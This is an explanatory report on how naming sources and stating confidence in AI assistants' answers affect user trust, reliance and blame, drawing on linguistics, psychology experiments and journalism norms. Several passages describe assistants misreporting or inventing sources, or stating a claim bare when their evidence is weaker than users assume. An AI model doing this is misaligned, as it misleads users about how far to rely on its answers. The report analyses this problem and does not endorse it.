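# Naming Sources and Stating Confidence in AI Assistants' Answers: Effects on User Trust and Overreliance

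## Saying where a claim comes from and saying how sure one is

An AI assistant answers questions in ordinary prose using a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. People ask assistants things they would once have asked a search engine or a knowledgeable friend, such as whether two medicines can be taken together, what a clause in a lease means, or when an application is due. Some answers are wrong, and wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. A reader who doesn't check a claim has little to judge it by except the wording around it.

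An attributional hedge, or attribution, gives the source of a claim ("according to the agency's notice"), and a confidence hedge gives the speaker's degree of certainty ("I'm not certain, but"). Linguists class both as hedges, phrases a speaker uses to stop short of flat assertion. A claim with neither is a bare claim. The practical question is which phrasing leads people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A phrase may well make people trust an assistant more without improving these decisions.

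The source of a claim and the speaker's certainty about it vary independently. Someone can say "the library's website gives six as closing time, and I'm sure that's right", or "a man at the bus stop told me six, which I doubt". They can also say they are sure it's six, or that they vaguely suspect it, without giving a source. Ordinary talk blurs the difference because people often name a source when they doubt the claim. "My brother says the shop is open" may encourage the listener to rely on the brother, or it may signal that the brother is to blame if the shop is closed.

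### Shields in doctors' talk

The term "hedge" goes back to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1972 examined words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy, as "sort of" does in "a penguin is sort of a bird". In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) analysed how physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. These doctors hedged a lot because they were often uncertain about the medicine itself, not only about the ethics or emotions of a case.

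Prince and colleagues distinguished two kinds of fuzziness. A survey of the field by Markkanen and Schröder (1997), *Hedging*, repeats their examples, "His feet were sort of blue" and "I think his feet were blue". "Sort of" makes the colour itself vague, while "I think" leaves the colour definite but weakens the speaker's commitment to it. Prince and colleagues called phrases like "sort of" approximators and phrases like "I think" shields, and held that a shield does not change the conditions under which the sentence is true.

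They then divided shields into plausibility shields and attribution shields, which are older names for the confidence hedge and the attributional hedge. Plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "probably", express the speaker's own doubt. Attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates" or "mother says that", make someone else responsible for how certain the claim is. A doctor who says "according to her estimates" may fully agree with the estimates or privately disbelieve them.

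Markkanen and Schröder agree with the linguist John Skelton that the division between approximators and shields is "sustainable only in the abstract", since a speaker who says "sort of blue" may also be protecting himself against being wrong. The distinction between the two kinds of shield is not always clear in use either. Cosman (2021), in *Hedging in Medical Communication*, a study of thirty Covid-19 articles from a leading medical journal, lists "presumably" with "according to" as an attribution shield, though "presumably" names no source. Still, the two kinds seem to be used differently. Ayine (2025), in *The role of plausibility and attribution shields in disease outbreak and risk communication*, sorted the shields in the summaries of 111 World Health Organization outbreak notices and found that attribution shields commonly went with appeals to evidence or to an institution's authority,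 while plausibility shields went with appeals to limited knowledge, common reason or circumstantial evidence.

The verb in an attribution can also signal how far to trust the source. Anspach (1989), in *Notes on the Sociology of Medical Discourse*, observed fifty case presentations by trainee doctors in two newborn intensive-care nurseries and an obstetrics and gynaecology service. The trainees sometimes gave a patient's account as fact ("she takes prenatal vitamins daily"), but more often wrote that the patient "states" or "reports" something, which marks it as hearsay. When the topic was smoking or drinking, the patient "denies" it, which implies that she may be hiding something. One trainee, presenting a case that an outside doctor had mishandled, first wrote in the notes that the cervix "was noted to be closed", then replaced this with "described as". Both versions rely on the same outside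 doctor, but only the second casts doubt on him. Anspach offers these as an outsider's readings, and some of the physicians replied that the style merely saved words. The point still applies to an assistant that sometimes writes "the notice states" and sometimes "the notice claims". An experiment that compares attributions with bare claims has to keep the verb the same, or it will mix the effect of attributing a claim with the effect of the verb.

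### Languages that mark the source in grammar

English lets its speakers leave out the source of a claim. Many other languages have a grammatical marker for the source, called an evidential, which is usually a verb ending or a particle. Turkish uses one past tense for "Ahmet came" if the speaker saw him arrive (*Ahmet geldi*) and another if not (*Ahmet gelmiş*). *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, de Haan's chapter in an atlas of the world's languages, gives these examples and also describes Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil. In Tuyuca, the verb in "the motor roared" takes an ending that shows the speaker heard the motor without seeing it. In Lezgian, spoken in the eastern Caucasus, a single suffix adds "they say" to "there will be a meeting today".

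How common evidentials are depends on what one counts. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, says that more than a quarter of the world's languages have them, and "at least a quarter" is the usual figure. De Haan, who also counts auxiliary verbs and particles, finds them in 237 of 418 sampled languages. Of those 237, 166 mark only indirect evidence, such as hearsay and inference, and 71 mark direct evidence too. English is not among the 237 because de Haan leaves out adverbs like "reportedly". Every language, with or without evidentials, has some way to mention a source, as Kittilä observes in *Evidentiality*.

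Evidentials let a language mark the source of a statement separately from the speaker's certainty. According to Aikhenvald, an evidential has no direct connection with truth or reliability, and a speaker can lie by choosing the wrong one. In Shipibo-Konibo, which has four evidentials, the reported form does not suggest doubt, and speakers add a separate marker to vouch for the statement or distance themselves from it. Speakers of Saaroa, a language of Taiwan, can combine the reported marker with a marker of doubt. In Estonian, by contrast, the reported form, as in "he is reported to be a doctor", has an overtone of "I don't vouch for it". Some languages also distinguish a report with no stated origin from one that names the person quoted, which is the difference in English between "experts say" and "according to the agency".

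Linguists disagree about whether markers of source (evidentials) and markers of certainty are separate categories. Aikhenvald insists that they are, and blames much of the confusion on translation. When a neutral reported form is translated into English as "they say", it picks up a doubt that the original lacked. Wintu, a language of California, had five evidentials in the 1930s. By the 1950s only two were left, both with strong overtones of certainty or doubt, and Aikhenvald tentatively attributes this shift to pressure from English. By contrast, linguists who study St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, analyse its evidentials as relatives of "might" and "must". Work on a neighbouring Salish language suggests that neither sweeping view is right.

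The linguist Martina Faller proposed a way to distinguish evidentials from markers of certainty that suits English phrases better than either extreme. As Mahr and Csibra (2021) summarise it in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, an evidential encodes the source and only implies something about the speaker's commitment, while a marker of certainty encodes the commitment and only implies something about the source. So "according to the agency" names the source but leaves the reader to guess how far the speaker stands behind the claim, while "probably" gives a degree of belief but leaves the reader to guess the basis for it. Mahr and Csibra went on to test what listeners actually infer.

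A stated source is also easier to challenge and check than a stated degree of confidence. Speakers of languages with evidentials query and correct one another's choice of marker. Aikhenvald cites a conversation in Wanka Quechua in which one speaker tells another that he reportedly entered her house, and he asks who says so. No one has documented a comparable habit of correcting markers of certainty, which Aikhenvald explains by politeness, since how strongly a person believes something is that person's own business. With an assistant, the obstacle is more practical. A reader can look up whether the notice gives the date in question, but can't tell from a single answer whether the assistant was right to be unsure. That would take a long run of answers, enough to show whether the assistant expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong.

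### One deadline in seven wordings

Suppose a charity asks an assistant for the application deadline for a public agency's grant, and the assistant's answer is 14 March. The assistant could word that answer in at least seven ways.

| Wording | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | The deadline is 14 March. |
| Unnamed attribution | Online sources say the deadline is 14 March. |
| Named attribution, no link | According to the agency's call for applications, the deadline is 14 March. |
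| Named attribution, link and excerpt | According to the agency's call for applications (link), the deadline is 14 March: "Applications close at 5 p.m. on 14 March." |
| First-person doubt | I'm not sure, but I think the deadline is 14 March. |
| Impersonal doubt | It's not clear, but the deadline appears to be 14 March. |
| Source plus reason for doubt | According to the agency's call for applications, the deadline is 14 March, but that call is last year's and I could not find a newer one. |

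The unnamed attribution looks like a source but gives the reader nothing to judge or look up. Once the answer names the agency's call, the charity can consider whether such a document is likely to be right, and can go and find it. Adding a link and excerpt makes it an inspectable source, one the reader can open from the answer itself. "I'm not sure" suggests a gap in the assistant's knowledge, so someone else may know the answer, whereas "it's not clear" suggests that the evidence would leave anyone unsure. Only the last wording gives a doubt the charity can act on, by looking for this year's call.

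None of the seven is a guarantee. An attribution is faithful if its source exists and contains what the assistant attributes to it. An assistant can write "according to the agency's call for applications" even when the call gives a different date, 4 March, or does not exist.

### What each hedge tells the reader about the odds

A little arithmetic separates the two hedges more sharply than the grammar does. For the date to reach the charity correctly by way of the agency's call, the assistant has to report the call faithfully and the call has to be right. Let *f* be the chance that the assistant reports the source faithfully, *r* the chance that the claim is true if the source does say it, and *b* the chance that the claim is true even though the assistant has misreported the source. Then

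P(true) = f·r + (1 − f)·b

With f = 0.9, r = 0.95 and b = 0.3, the first term is 0.855 and the second 0.03, so the date has a 0.885 chance of being right. The reason *b* is above zero is that a misreport can land on the truth by accident: a model may attach an invented document to a date it picked up correctly somewhere else. (The formula treats faithfulness as all or nothing, which is a simplification, as real sources sometimes half support a claim.)

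An attribution helps the reader estimate *r*, because most people have some idea how often a funding agency gets its own deadline right, and how often a forum post does. It doesn't help with *f*, since its wording is the same whether or not the assistant has read the call properly. A reader who takes the attribution at face value acts as if *f* were 1, and so believes the date with probability *r*. This is too high by (1 − f)(r − b), or a tolerable 0.065 with the figures above. But if *f* drops to 0.6, the true chance that the date is right falls to 0.69, while the reader still puts it at 0.95.

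The excess also grows with *r*, so misreporting a source distorts belief more when the source is more reputable. Citing better authorities may therefore not be enough by itself to make assistants safer to use. If *f* stays at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3, but a forum that is right 60% of the time replaces the agency, the face-value reader overshoots by 0.12, compared with 0.26 for the agency.

Opening the link settles *f*. If the call gives 14 March, the chance that the claim is true rises to 0.95. If it gives something else, the chance falls to 0.3, but the charity has probably now found the correct date.

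A confidence hedge covers the whole sum. An assistant that writes "I'm about 88% sure" is estimating P(true), and that estimate can in principle account for the assistant's own tendency to misreport, which an attribution cannot do. But the hedge leaves out the grounds for that estimate. Suppose a second assistant never misquotes (f = 1) but draws on a source that is right only 88.5% of the time. Both assistants should express the same confidence, yet the charity should respond to them differently. It should check the first assistant's answer against the call, but checking the second's would only confirm that the assistant reported the call correctly, so the charity would do better to telephone the agency. The charity cannot tell from "probably" which situation it is in unless the assistant adds its reason for doubt. If that reason is that the call is last year's, the weak point is *r*, and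 rereading the call more carefully will not help.

All this assumes that the assistant's stated confidence is reliable. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of going wrong

Researchers who compare phrasings often ask people how much they trust the assistant, usually on a rating scale. Trust in this sense is an attitude, the user's view that an answer or an assistant is dependable, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer. A user can do one without the other. Someone in a hurry may rate an assistant poorly but still follow its answer because checking takes ten minutes, and someone who rates it highly may still verify anything to do with money.

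Users overrely on an assistant when they accept wrong answers and underrely when they reject right ones. Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong answers they accept, and underreliance as the share of right answers they reject. The invented figures below are for a user who sees 50 right and 50 wrong answers under each of four phrasings. A good decision is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

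| Phrasing | Trust rating (1 to 7) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 4.5 | 35 | 25 | 30% | 50% | 60 |
| Phrase that reassures about everything | 5.5 | 45 | 35 | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| Phrase that casts doubt on everything | 3.5 | 25 | 15 | 50% | 30% | 60 |
| Phrase that helps tell answers apart | 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 80 |

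The reassuring phrase gets the highest trust rating but doesn't improve users' decisions, because they accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. The phrase that casts doubt on everything cuts overreliance from 50% to 30%, but it reduces acceptance of right answers at the same rate. Measuring only overreliance would make it look successful. The phrase that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones has the same trust rating as the bare claim, so its benefit would not show up in a trust questionnaire alone.

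The even split of right and wrong answers makes this argument look slightly stronger than it is. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right. With the same rates of acceptance, the reassuring phrase now raises good decisions from 66 to 78, because accepting more answers helps when most of them are true. Compared with the bare claim, the phrase leads users to accept 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, users are better off with the phrase. But a charity that rejects a correct deadline loses the time it takes to telephone the agency, while one that accepts a wrong deadline may lose the grant. If a wrong acceptance is more than four times as harmful as a needless rejection, the phrase does more harm than good even when the assistant is right 80% of the time.

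A phrase can lower overreliance without a matching rise in underreliance only if it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A confidence hedge can do this if the assistant uses it more often when it is wrong, but "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer doesn't help. Nor does "according to the agency" if the assistant is as likely to write it when misreporting the agency as when reporting it accurately. A link can help readers who open it even if one appears on every answer, because the linked page will support some answers and contradict others.

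## What an attribution does to belief and blame

People tend to believe a claim less when the speaker passes it on as hearsay. This may be because hearsay is weaker evidence than observation, or because a speaker who only repeats a claim has not vouched for it. In conversation, weaker evidence and a lack of vouching usually occur together, but they may not for an assistant. An assistant's evidence can be good or bad, like a person's, but it isn't obvious what an assistant risks if its answer is wrong.

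### Two reasons to discount hearsay

On the reliability account, listeners rank kinds of evidence by how likely each is to be right. A person who watched a basketball game saw the result directly. Hearsay has more chances to go wrong, because one person had to see the game and describe it, and another had to understand the description and repeat it. On this account, a source phrase works like an argument, because it gives listeners a reason for or against the claim to weigh for themselves.

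On the commitment account, a source phrase changes what the speaker takes responsibility for. Speakers lose standing if what they assert turns out to be false. A speaker who says "I saw that the Lakers won" stakes her standing on the Lakers having won and on her own knowledge of it. If she says "somebody told me that the Lakers won", she stakes it only on having heard it, and she can blame her source if the Lakers lost. Listeners believe her less because she has risked less. In Cuzco Quechua, the evidential for reported claims lets speakers pass on a claim without vouching for it at all. The linguist AnderBois discusses a speaker who reports a claim about money and then denies it: "that's not true, as you have seen, they don't leave me one sol". In Faller's view, a speaker who uses this form presents the claim without asserting it.

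Legal bans on hearsay, which existed in ancient Athens and medieval Europe, make sense on either account. The story may have been garbled on its way to court, and the person who started it isn't there to answer for it.

Mahr and Csibra argue that reliability can't be the whole explanation, because people can easily lie about their evidence. If "I saw it" made people more believable at no risk, dishonest speakers would say it constantly and listeners would learn to ignore it. So speakers who use the phrase must face some penalty when they are wrong. This is a good argument that the penalty exists, but it doesn't show that listeners think about it when they decide what to believe. They could rank evidence by reliability and punish liars later.

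The accounts predict different things about blame. If listeners use a source phrase only to rank evidence, it should change how much they believe a speaker but not how much they blame her for being wrong. If the phrase changes what she has vouched for, belief and blame should rise or fall together.

### Two brothers and a basketball game

Mahr and Csibra tested this with four short everyday stories. In one, you are a Boston Celtics fan who missed a game against the Los Angeles Lakers, and you ask your brothers David and Carl how it went. David says the Lakers won 105 to 92, but Carl says they won by two points, so at most one of them can be right. Each answer began with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or gave no source.

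Before either brother spoke, participants rated how likely each result was. They then rated how much they believed each brother. After learning that the Celtics had won, they rated how much they blamed each brother "for misleading you". All the scales ran from 1 to 6. Mahr and Csibra recruited 509 people online and excluded 82 who gave the same answer to every question in one of the tasks, which left 427.

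| Comparison | Difference in belief | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Somebody told me" against a bare claim | −1.73 | −1.54 |
| "I saw" against "somebody told me" | +1.75 | +1.57 |
| "I saw" against a bare claim | +0.25 | +0.23 |

The largest possible difference is 5 points, so hearsay lowered both belief in a brother and blame of him by about a third of the scale. Adding "I saw" to a bare claim made little difference. The gain in belief fell short of the threshold Mahr and Csibra had set to allow for multiple tests, although the gain in blame passed it. They cite a similar result with children aged six to eight, who preferred first-hand testimony about improbable events only when the alternative was hearsay. First-hand testimony on its own didn't change what the children believed.

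The design probably exaggerates the effect of hearsay. The brothers contradict each other, so anyone who believes Carl more has to believe David less, whereas a user normally sees only one answer from an assistant.

When both brothers made bare claims, participants tended to blame the one they had believed more. This tendency was stronger when one brother spoke from hearsay, but no stronger when one said "I saw." How likely participants had thought each result beforehand affected belief but not blame. The coefficient for belief was 0.41 when both claims were bare, but only about 0.18 when one was hearsay and the other bare. With two bare claims, participants had little to judge by except how plausible each score sounded. When the wordings differed, they seem to have relied on the wording instead.

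None of this shows that people believe a speaker because they hold him responsible. As Mahr and Csibra acknowledge, people may instead blame a speaker more because they believed him. The wording of their question makes this quite likely. A participant who never believed David was not misled, and so has little reason to blame him "for misleading you", whatever he had vouched for. A cleaner test would change what the speaker stands to lose without changing the source phrase, for instance by having David bet ten dollars on the score.

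### Bare claims pass for eyewitness reports

Mahr and Csibra suspected that "I saw" added so little because participants had already taken the bare claims as eyewitness reports. If your brother tells you the score without saying how he knows it, you assume he watched the game. In Experiment 2, 183 people rated their belief in the same stories, did 50 sums as a distraction, and then took a surprise test on whether each speaker had said "I saw", "somebody told me" or neither. They correctly remembered 68% of the "I saw" claims, 64% of the hearsay and 56% of the bare claims. When they misremembered a bare claim, they recalled it as "I saw" 86% of the time on average. When they misremembered hearsay, they recalled it as "I saw" only about half the time, so they weren't simply guessing "I saw" whenever their memory failed.

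Participants also gave higher belief ratings to claims they later remembered as "I saw", whatever the actual wording. Experiment 3, with 159 people, replicated the memory result and added blame ratings. Belief and blame ratings rose together for claims that people remembered as "I saw" or "somebody told me", but not for those they remembered as having no attribution. The commitment account predicts this pattern, but blame explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in belief.

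Degen, Trotzke and colleagues (2019), in *Definitely, maybe*, found the same assumption with statements about the present. Participants imagined sitting in a windowless room when a friend walks in and says that it is raining, must be raining, is probably raining or might be raining. Participants believed most strongly that it was raining after the bare statement, 24 points above "must" on a 100-point scale in the English version. They were also more likely to infer that the friend had direct evidence, such as seeing the raindrops. With every wording, they thought the friend was more certain than they were themselves. The experiment covered bare claims and confidence hedges but not attributions, since none of the four wordings names a source.

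### When the source knows more than the speaker

"Somebody told me" names no source and is about the weakest attribution there is. Mahr and Csibra note that hearsay may lose its disadvantage when the speaker names a source. Their example is a doctor, who may know more than you do about what causes the symptoms you feel. "Somebody told me the lump is harmless" is probably less convincing than "the lump is harmless", while "my oncologist told me the lump is harmless" is probably more convincing than either. The two attributions have the same grammar. Whether an attribution weakens or strengthens a claim depends on how the source compares with the evidence the listener would otherwise have assumed.

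Before they tested the wordings about rain, Degen and colleagues asked people how likely something was, given different pieces of evidence. Inference scored lower than direct observation on average, but reports did not score reliably lower. "Your spouse tells you that dinner is ready" was one of the three strongest pieces of evidence, along with seeing raindrops fall and knowing that the coffee had stood on the table for an hour. Only two of the twenty items were reports, the spouse's and an online weather report, and most people would trust both sources on their subjects. The ratings therefore count against a fixed ranking in which any report comes below anything seen, but they don't show that reports in general are as good as observation.

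People who pass on rumours also cite credible sources. In *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020), 1,824 people across four studies read a rumour and passed it on. Most attributed it to a friend or to a well-placed person a friend knew, such as "my friend's father, who's a cop". Credible sources made the rumours seem more plausible and made people more willing to share them. Participants also shortened the chain, so something a friend had heard from another friend became something "a friend" had said. An assistant would do the same if it credited a news site with a figure the site had copied from a press release.

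Mahr and Csibra see this habit as a way to gain belief while avoiding responsibility, which is awkward for the commitment account. "Somebody told me" lowers both belief and blame, as that account predicts. But naming an authority may raise belief while lowering blame for the speaker, because she can point to the authority if the claim is wrong. Her own commitment then can't be what raises belief. A defender of the account could reply that listeners rely on the authority's commitment instead, since an oncologist has a reputation to lose. But then listeners are judging how good the source is, which is close to the reliability account. Mahr and Csibra's experiments had no named sources, so their data can't show which account is right here.

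### What a false claim costs a speaker who hedged

Speakers can also try to avoid blame by expressing doubt. The linguist McCready has argued that phrases like "I suspect that" help protect speakers' reputations, so that others will still cooperate with them after an honest mistake. Collins and Hahn (2019) tested this idea in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*.

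In the first four of six experiments, participants rated how reliable a source was, read an implausible claim from that source, and rated the source again. In one example, a clinical nurse specialist recommended valium for a severe cough. Some participants read the claim without a hedge, while others read it with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think" at the start. The source lost credibility in every version, and the hedges made no reliable difference. Participants in the third experiment noticed the hedges, rating the strength of "I suspect" claims at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for unhedged claims, but they lowered their ratings of the source just as much.

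The last two experiments had about 200 participants each and used a 0-to-100 scale. A comparison group rated the sources without reading any claim from them. In Experiment 6, the participants who read a claim also learned that it was wrong.

| What the source said | Rated reliability, truth unknown (Experiment 5) | Rated reliability, claim wrong (Experiment 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 74 | 77 |
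| Bare claim | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that..." | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think..." | 49 | 30 |

In Experiment 6, "I might be wrong" scored five points better than the bare claim, but the margins of uncertainty overlapped, and Collins and Hahn do not count the difference as clear evidence that the hedge protected anyone.

Other researchers have found that expressing doubt does protect speakers who turn out to be wrong. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues gave participants the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the unconfident one more once the advice proved misguided. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* reports two experiments with students in which errors damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that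 of hesitant ones. In a study described in The Psychologist, 103 participants judged conflicting testimony from a confident and an uncertain witness to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but preferred the uncertain one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

The studies may disagree because their designs differed. The advisers and the accident witnesses appeared in pairs, one confident and one not. Each of Collins and Hahn's participants saw only one wording, and they suggest that a hedge may need a clear contrast to work. The claims they tested were also implausible from the start. A nurse who suspects that valium is good for a cough looks incompetent however tentatively she says it, but a hedge might do more for someone whose sensible forecast turned out wrong. If contrast matters, an assistant would gain no protection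 from hedging every answer but might gain some from hedging selectively.

Vullioud and colleagues also compared confidence with competence. Both qualities made advice persuasive, but when the advice failed, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one. This result is better evidence for the commitment account than the story of the two brothers.

Such penalties depend on listeners finding out. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings, but that people again treated confidence as a sign of credibility when information about accuracy was unavailable or costly. People in the study were also less likely to check confident advice, which makes a confident adviser's errors harder to catch.

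Mahr and Csibra tested the attribution "somebody told me" and measured blame, while Collins and Hahn tested the confidence hedge "I suspect" and measured reliability. At face value, only the attribution protects a speaker. Mahr and Csibra suggest that this is because a report commits the speaker to less. But the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because people can forgive someone for a mistake and still trust them less afterwards.

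### Shields that a patient may not notice

An attribution can lower a speaker's commitment without the listener realising it. *The pragmatics of diagnostic uncertainty* examines how clinicians worded diagnoses in 16 role-plays. In the role-plays linked to diagnostic error, clinicians relied heavily on evidence and expressed doubt only indirectly, through hesitations, false starts and long introductory phrases. The researchers suggest that clinicians used the evidence and the phrases as shields, like the attribution shields of Prince and colleagues, to signal that they weren't committed to the diagnosis. A patient who misses the signal may understand the diagnosis differently from the clinician.

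A clinician who says "the scan points to a sprain" may be avoiding making the claim herself, but the patient may take the scan as proof and believe the claim more, even though she has committed to it less. Sixteen role-plays can't show that shields cause errors. A clinician who is struggling with a case is likely both to hesitate and to get it wrong, which may well explain the link. The link would still be useful to an assistant's users if assistants also tended to name sources when their answers were less reliable. But the attribution would be the only sign users had, since they can't hear an assistant hesitate.

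### Whom users blame when an assistant is wrong

All the speakers in these experiments were people. David's bare claim did well because participants assumed he had watched the game, and "somebody told me" did worse by comparison. An assistant can observe some things, such as what happens when it runs a program, but most of what it tells people comes from text that others wrote. Mahr and Csibra also limited their stories to particular past events, because "I saw" carries less authority for general claims. Many questions to assistants are about general facts, such as whether two medicines are safe together. There is therefore little reason to expect the same 1.73-point drop when an assistant attributes its answer to somebody else.

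Users' assumptions about an answer that names no source probably matter more. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure in assertion* (2026) reports an experiment in which listeners' expectations about a speaker's evidence depended on the context. They expected the speaker to mark a claim as hearsay when her evidence was less direct than the context suggested, but not when it was more direct. Someone who asks an assistant for a grant deadline may well expect it to have checked the agency's page. The agency's call for applications would meet that expectation, but a forum post would not. If the assistant has only the forum post, stating the deadline without naming the source would be misleading, because the user would assume better evidence than there is.

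The commitment account is harder to apply to assistants. David risks his standing with a sibling he will see again. An assistant has no comparable stake, although its developer does, since users can go elsewhere. When an answer "according to the agency" turns out to be wrong, a user could blame the assistant, its developer, the agency, or himself for not checking. Even for human speakers, it is unclear where the blame goes. Mahr and Csibra collected ratings of the two brothers but not of the "somebody", so the blame David avoided may have passed to his informant, or there may have been less of it.

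It should also matter where the error came from. A speaker who says "somebody told me" still vouches that somebody did. Participants given the basketball story learned that the score was wrong, but not whether anyone had told it to David. It makes sense to blame the agency if it published the wrong date, but an assistant that misread the call has broken the only commitment it made. An experiment on assistants would need to vary the attribution and the origin of the error separately, ask users to divide the blame, and then see whether they accept the assistant's next answer.

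If a charity misses its deadline because the assistant misread the agency's call, and nobody checks the call, the charity may well blame the agency and keep relying on the assistant.

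## What research on news and persuasion found about naming sources

Much of what news reporters publish is secondhand, yet readers rely on it every day. News organisations have detailed rules for saying where such information came from, and researchers have been testing how sources affect readers since the mid-20th century.

### What reporters attribute, and to whom

An attribution in a news story shows readers what a claim rests on and separates the reporter's voice from the source's. A reporter who writes "the mayor said the bridge is safe" vouches only that the mayor said so. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm. Under the rules in AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, reporters should put the attribution in the same sentence as the information, just before or after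 it. They should repeat it when they give further details from the same source, unless the context makes the source perfectly clear.

Under this rule, an unattributed claim in an AP story should be either beyond reasonable dispute or something AP established itself. Mahr and Csibra's participants tended to take unattributed claims for eyewitness reports. AP's readers would be roughly right to do the same, but an assistant's unattributed claims carry no such assurance.

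In its statement of news values, the Associated Press (2024) asks for a source's full name and enough detail to show why the person is credible. Reporters must say when a quotation comes from a document and credit information from the internet to its original source. If AP uses another outlet's anonymous material, it must credit that outlet and include the outlet's description of its source. Readers can then see both the outlet and its source, whereas people who passed on rumours in experiments by Altay and colleagues tended to leave out one of the two. Mongabay, an environmental news site, asks its writers in *Source information* to name any publication they rely on and link to the relevant page, so readers can inspect the source.

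Reporters mostly use "said" to attribute quotations. In Online Journalism Blog's (2017) count of 30 recent stories from three British and American outlets, "said" and its variants introduced two-thirds of the quotations and "told" another 11%. Journalism teachers prefer "said" because it is neutral. Oxford University Press' *Verbs to avoid for attribution*, a page from a reporting textbook, warns that "claimed" casts doubt on a source and that "admitted" implies a confession. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* allows "claimed" for something unverified or possibly false. The word attributes a statement and signals doubt about it, but gives no reason for the doubt. "According to" is the usual phrase for studies and other inanimate sources, and CSUN's *Journalism 110 Attribution*, from a university course, advises against using it for people. Assistants draw mostly on documents,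 so "according to" would usually be the conventional choice for them too.

AP allows anonymous sources only if the material is information rather than opinion and is vital to the story, the reporter has no other way to get it, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager must learn who the source is and approve the material, and AP routinely looks for a second source. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and describe the source more specifically than "a source", for example as "a senior official in the British Foreign Office". NPR (2025), the American public radio network, gives a similar example of "a senior State Department official" who was "not authorized to speak to the media". AP also bans vague references to "diplomats" or "analysts" for views that reporters could easily get elsewhere.

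An anonymous source in an AP story is anonymous only to the reader. The reporter and the manager both know the source's name and have judged whether the source was in a position to have the information. "Experts say" in an assistant's answer looks similar but may not refer to any particular expert.

### How much a named source persuades

Naming sources has had a much weaker effect in experiments than AP implies when it maintains that nobody can dispute a report full of verifiable facts from named, authoritative sources. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), combined studies that compared a persuasive message naming its sources with one that gave the same information without naming them. Some of the studies changed nothing else, while others also changed a second feature of the message. O'Keefe expressed each result as a correlation, in which zero means naming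 sources made no difference and a positive number means it helped.

| Outcome | What differed between the messages | Comparisons | Participants | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Only the naming of sources | 13 | 2,106 | 0.073 | 0.018 to 0.128 |
| Persuasion | Naming of sources and something else | 10 | 3,252 | 0.050 | −0.043 to 0.144 |
| Credibility | Only the naming of sources | 4 | 553 | 0.169 | 0.028 to 0.311 |
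| Credibility | Naming of sources and something else | 6 | 2,048 | 0.009 | −0.170 to 0.188 |

The best evidence comes from comparisons that changed only whether sources were named, and these show a small gain in persuasion (a correlation of 0.073). If a message persuades half of its readers overall, that correlation corresponds to persuading about 54% of those who saw the sources and 46% of those who didn't. The effect on credibility is larger, at about 58% against 42% by the same conversion, but it is based on only four comparisons. Naming sources seems to improve people's opinion of a communicator more than it increases their acceptance of the claim, much as users' trust in an assistant can differ from their reliance on it.

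O'Keefe found no striking difference in how much naming sources helped communicators with low and higher initial credibility. If sources persuade people by making the communicator more credible, which is an obvious explanation, the low-credibility group should have gained more because it had more room to improve. A developer therefore can't assume that citations will help most with users who distrust assistants.

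Nearly all the messages cited sources that readers were likely to respect. Few studies varied the quality of the source, and their results conflict. In one, citing poor sources made a message less persuasive than citing none, while in another, citing sources of low credibility made it more persuasive than citing none. O'Keefe concludes only that naming sources helps when they are recognisably sound. The analysis also can't separate claims with no attribution from claims attributed to unnamed sources, since a message containing "studies show" without identifying the studies would count as naming no source.

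Experiments with news stories are rarer. Matthews, in *Source Attribution and Perceptual Effects*, counts only a handful of studies on how attribution affects readers' view of a story's quality or objectivity. Sundar's *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (1998) was one of the earliest experiments with online news. In it, 48 people each read three stories with quotations from sources and three without. They rated the stories with quotations as more credible and higher in quality, but did not like them more or think them more newsworthy. Because each participant read both kinds of story, the difference may have been more noticeable than it would be to someone reading a single article. A quotation also adds the source's own words, so the result may not apply when a story only names its source with a phrase like "according to".

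In *The context of content*, an experiment with 1,979 people, participants found arguments in news articles more credible when they came from experts than when they came from random citizens. It made no difference whether the article appeared on the website of an interest group or of an independent quality newspaper.

### The same name can raise or lower belief

A well-known source doesn't have the same effect on everyone. Blom (2013), in *Fact or Fiction*, showed 1,329 American adults a headline claiming that the number of polar bears at the North Pole had increased. A third were told that it came from CNN, a third that it came from Fox News, and the rest saw no source. Belief in the headline depended on how much people trusted the network and how much they expected such a claim from it. People who trusted the network believed the headline more when they expected the network to say it, while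 the same expectation made people who distrusted the network believe it less.

A distrusted network can therefore be more believable when it reports something unexpected. The psychologist Harold Kelley had argued that people find a source more honest when it appears to speak against its own interest. Blom's results suggest that this applies mainly to sources people distrust, because people believe a trusted source even when it says what they expect.

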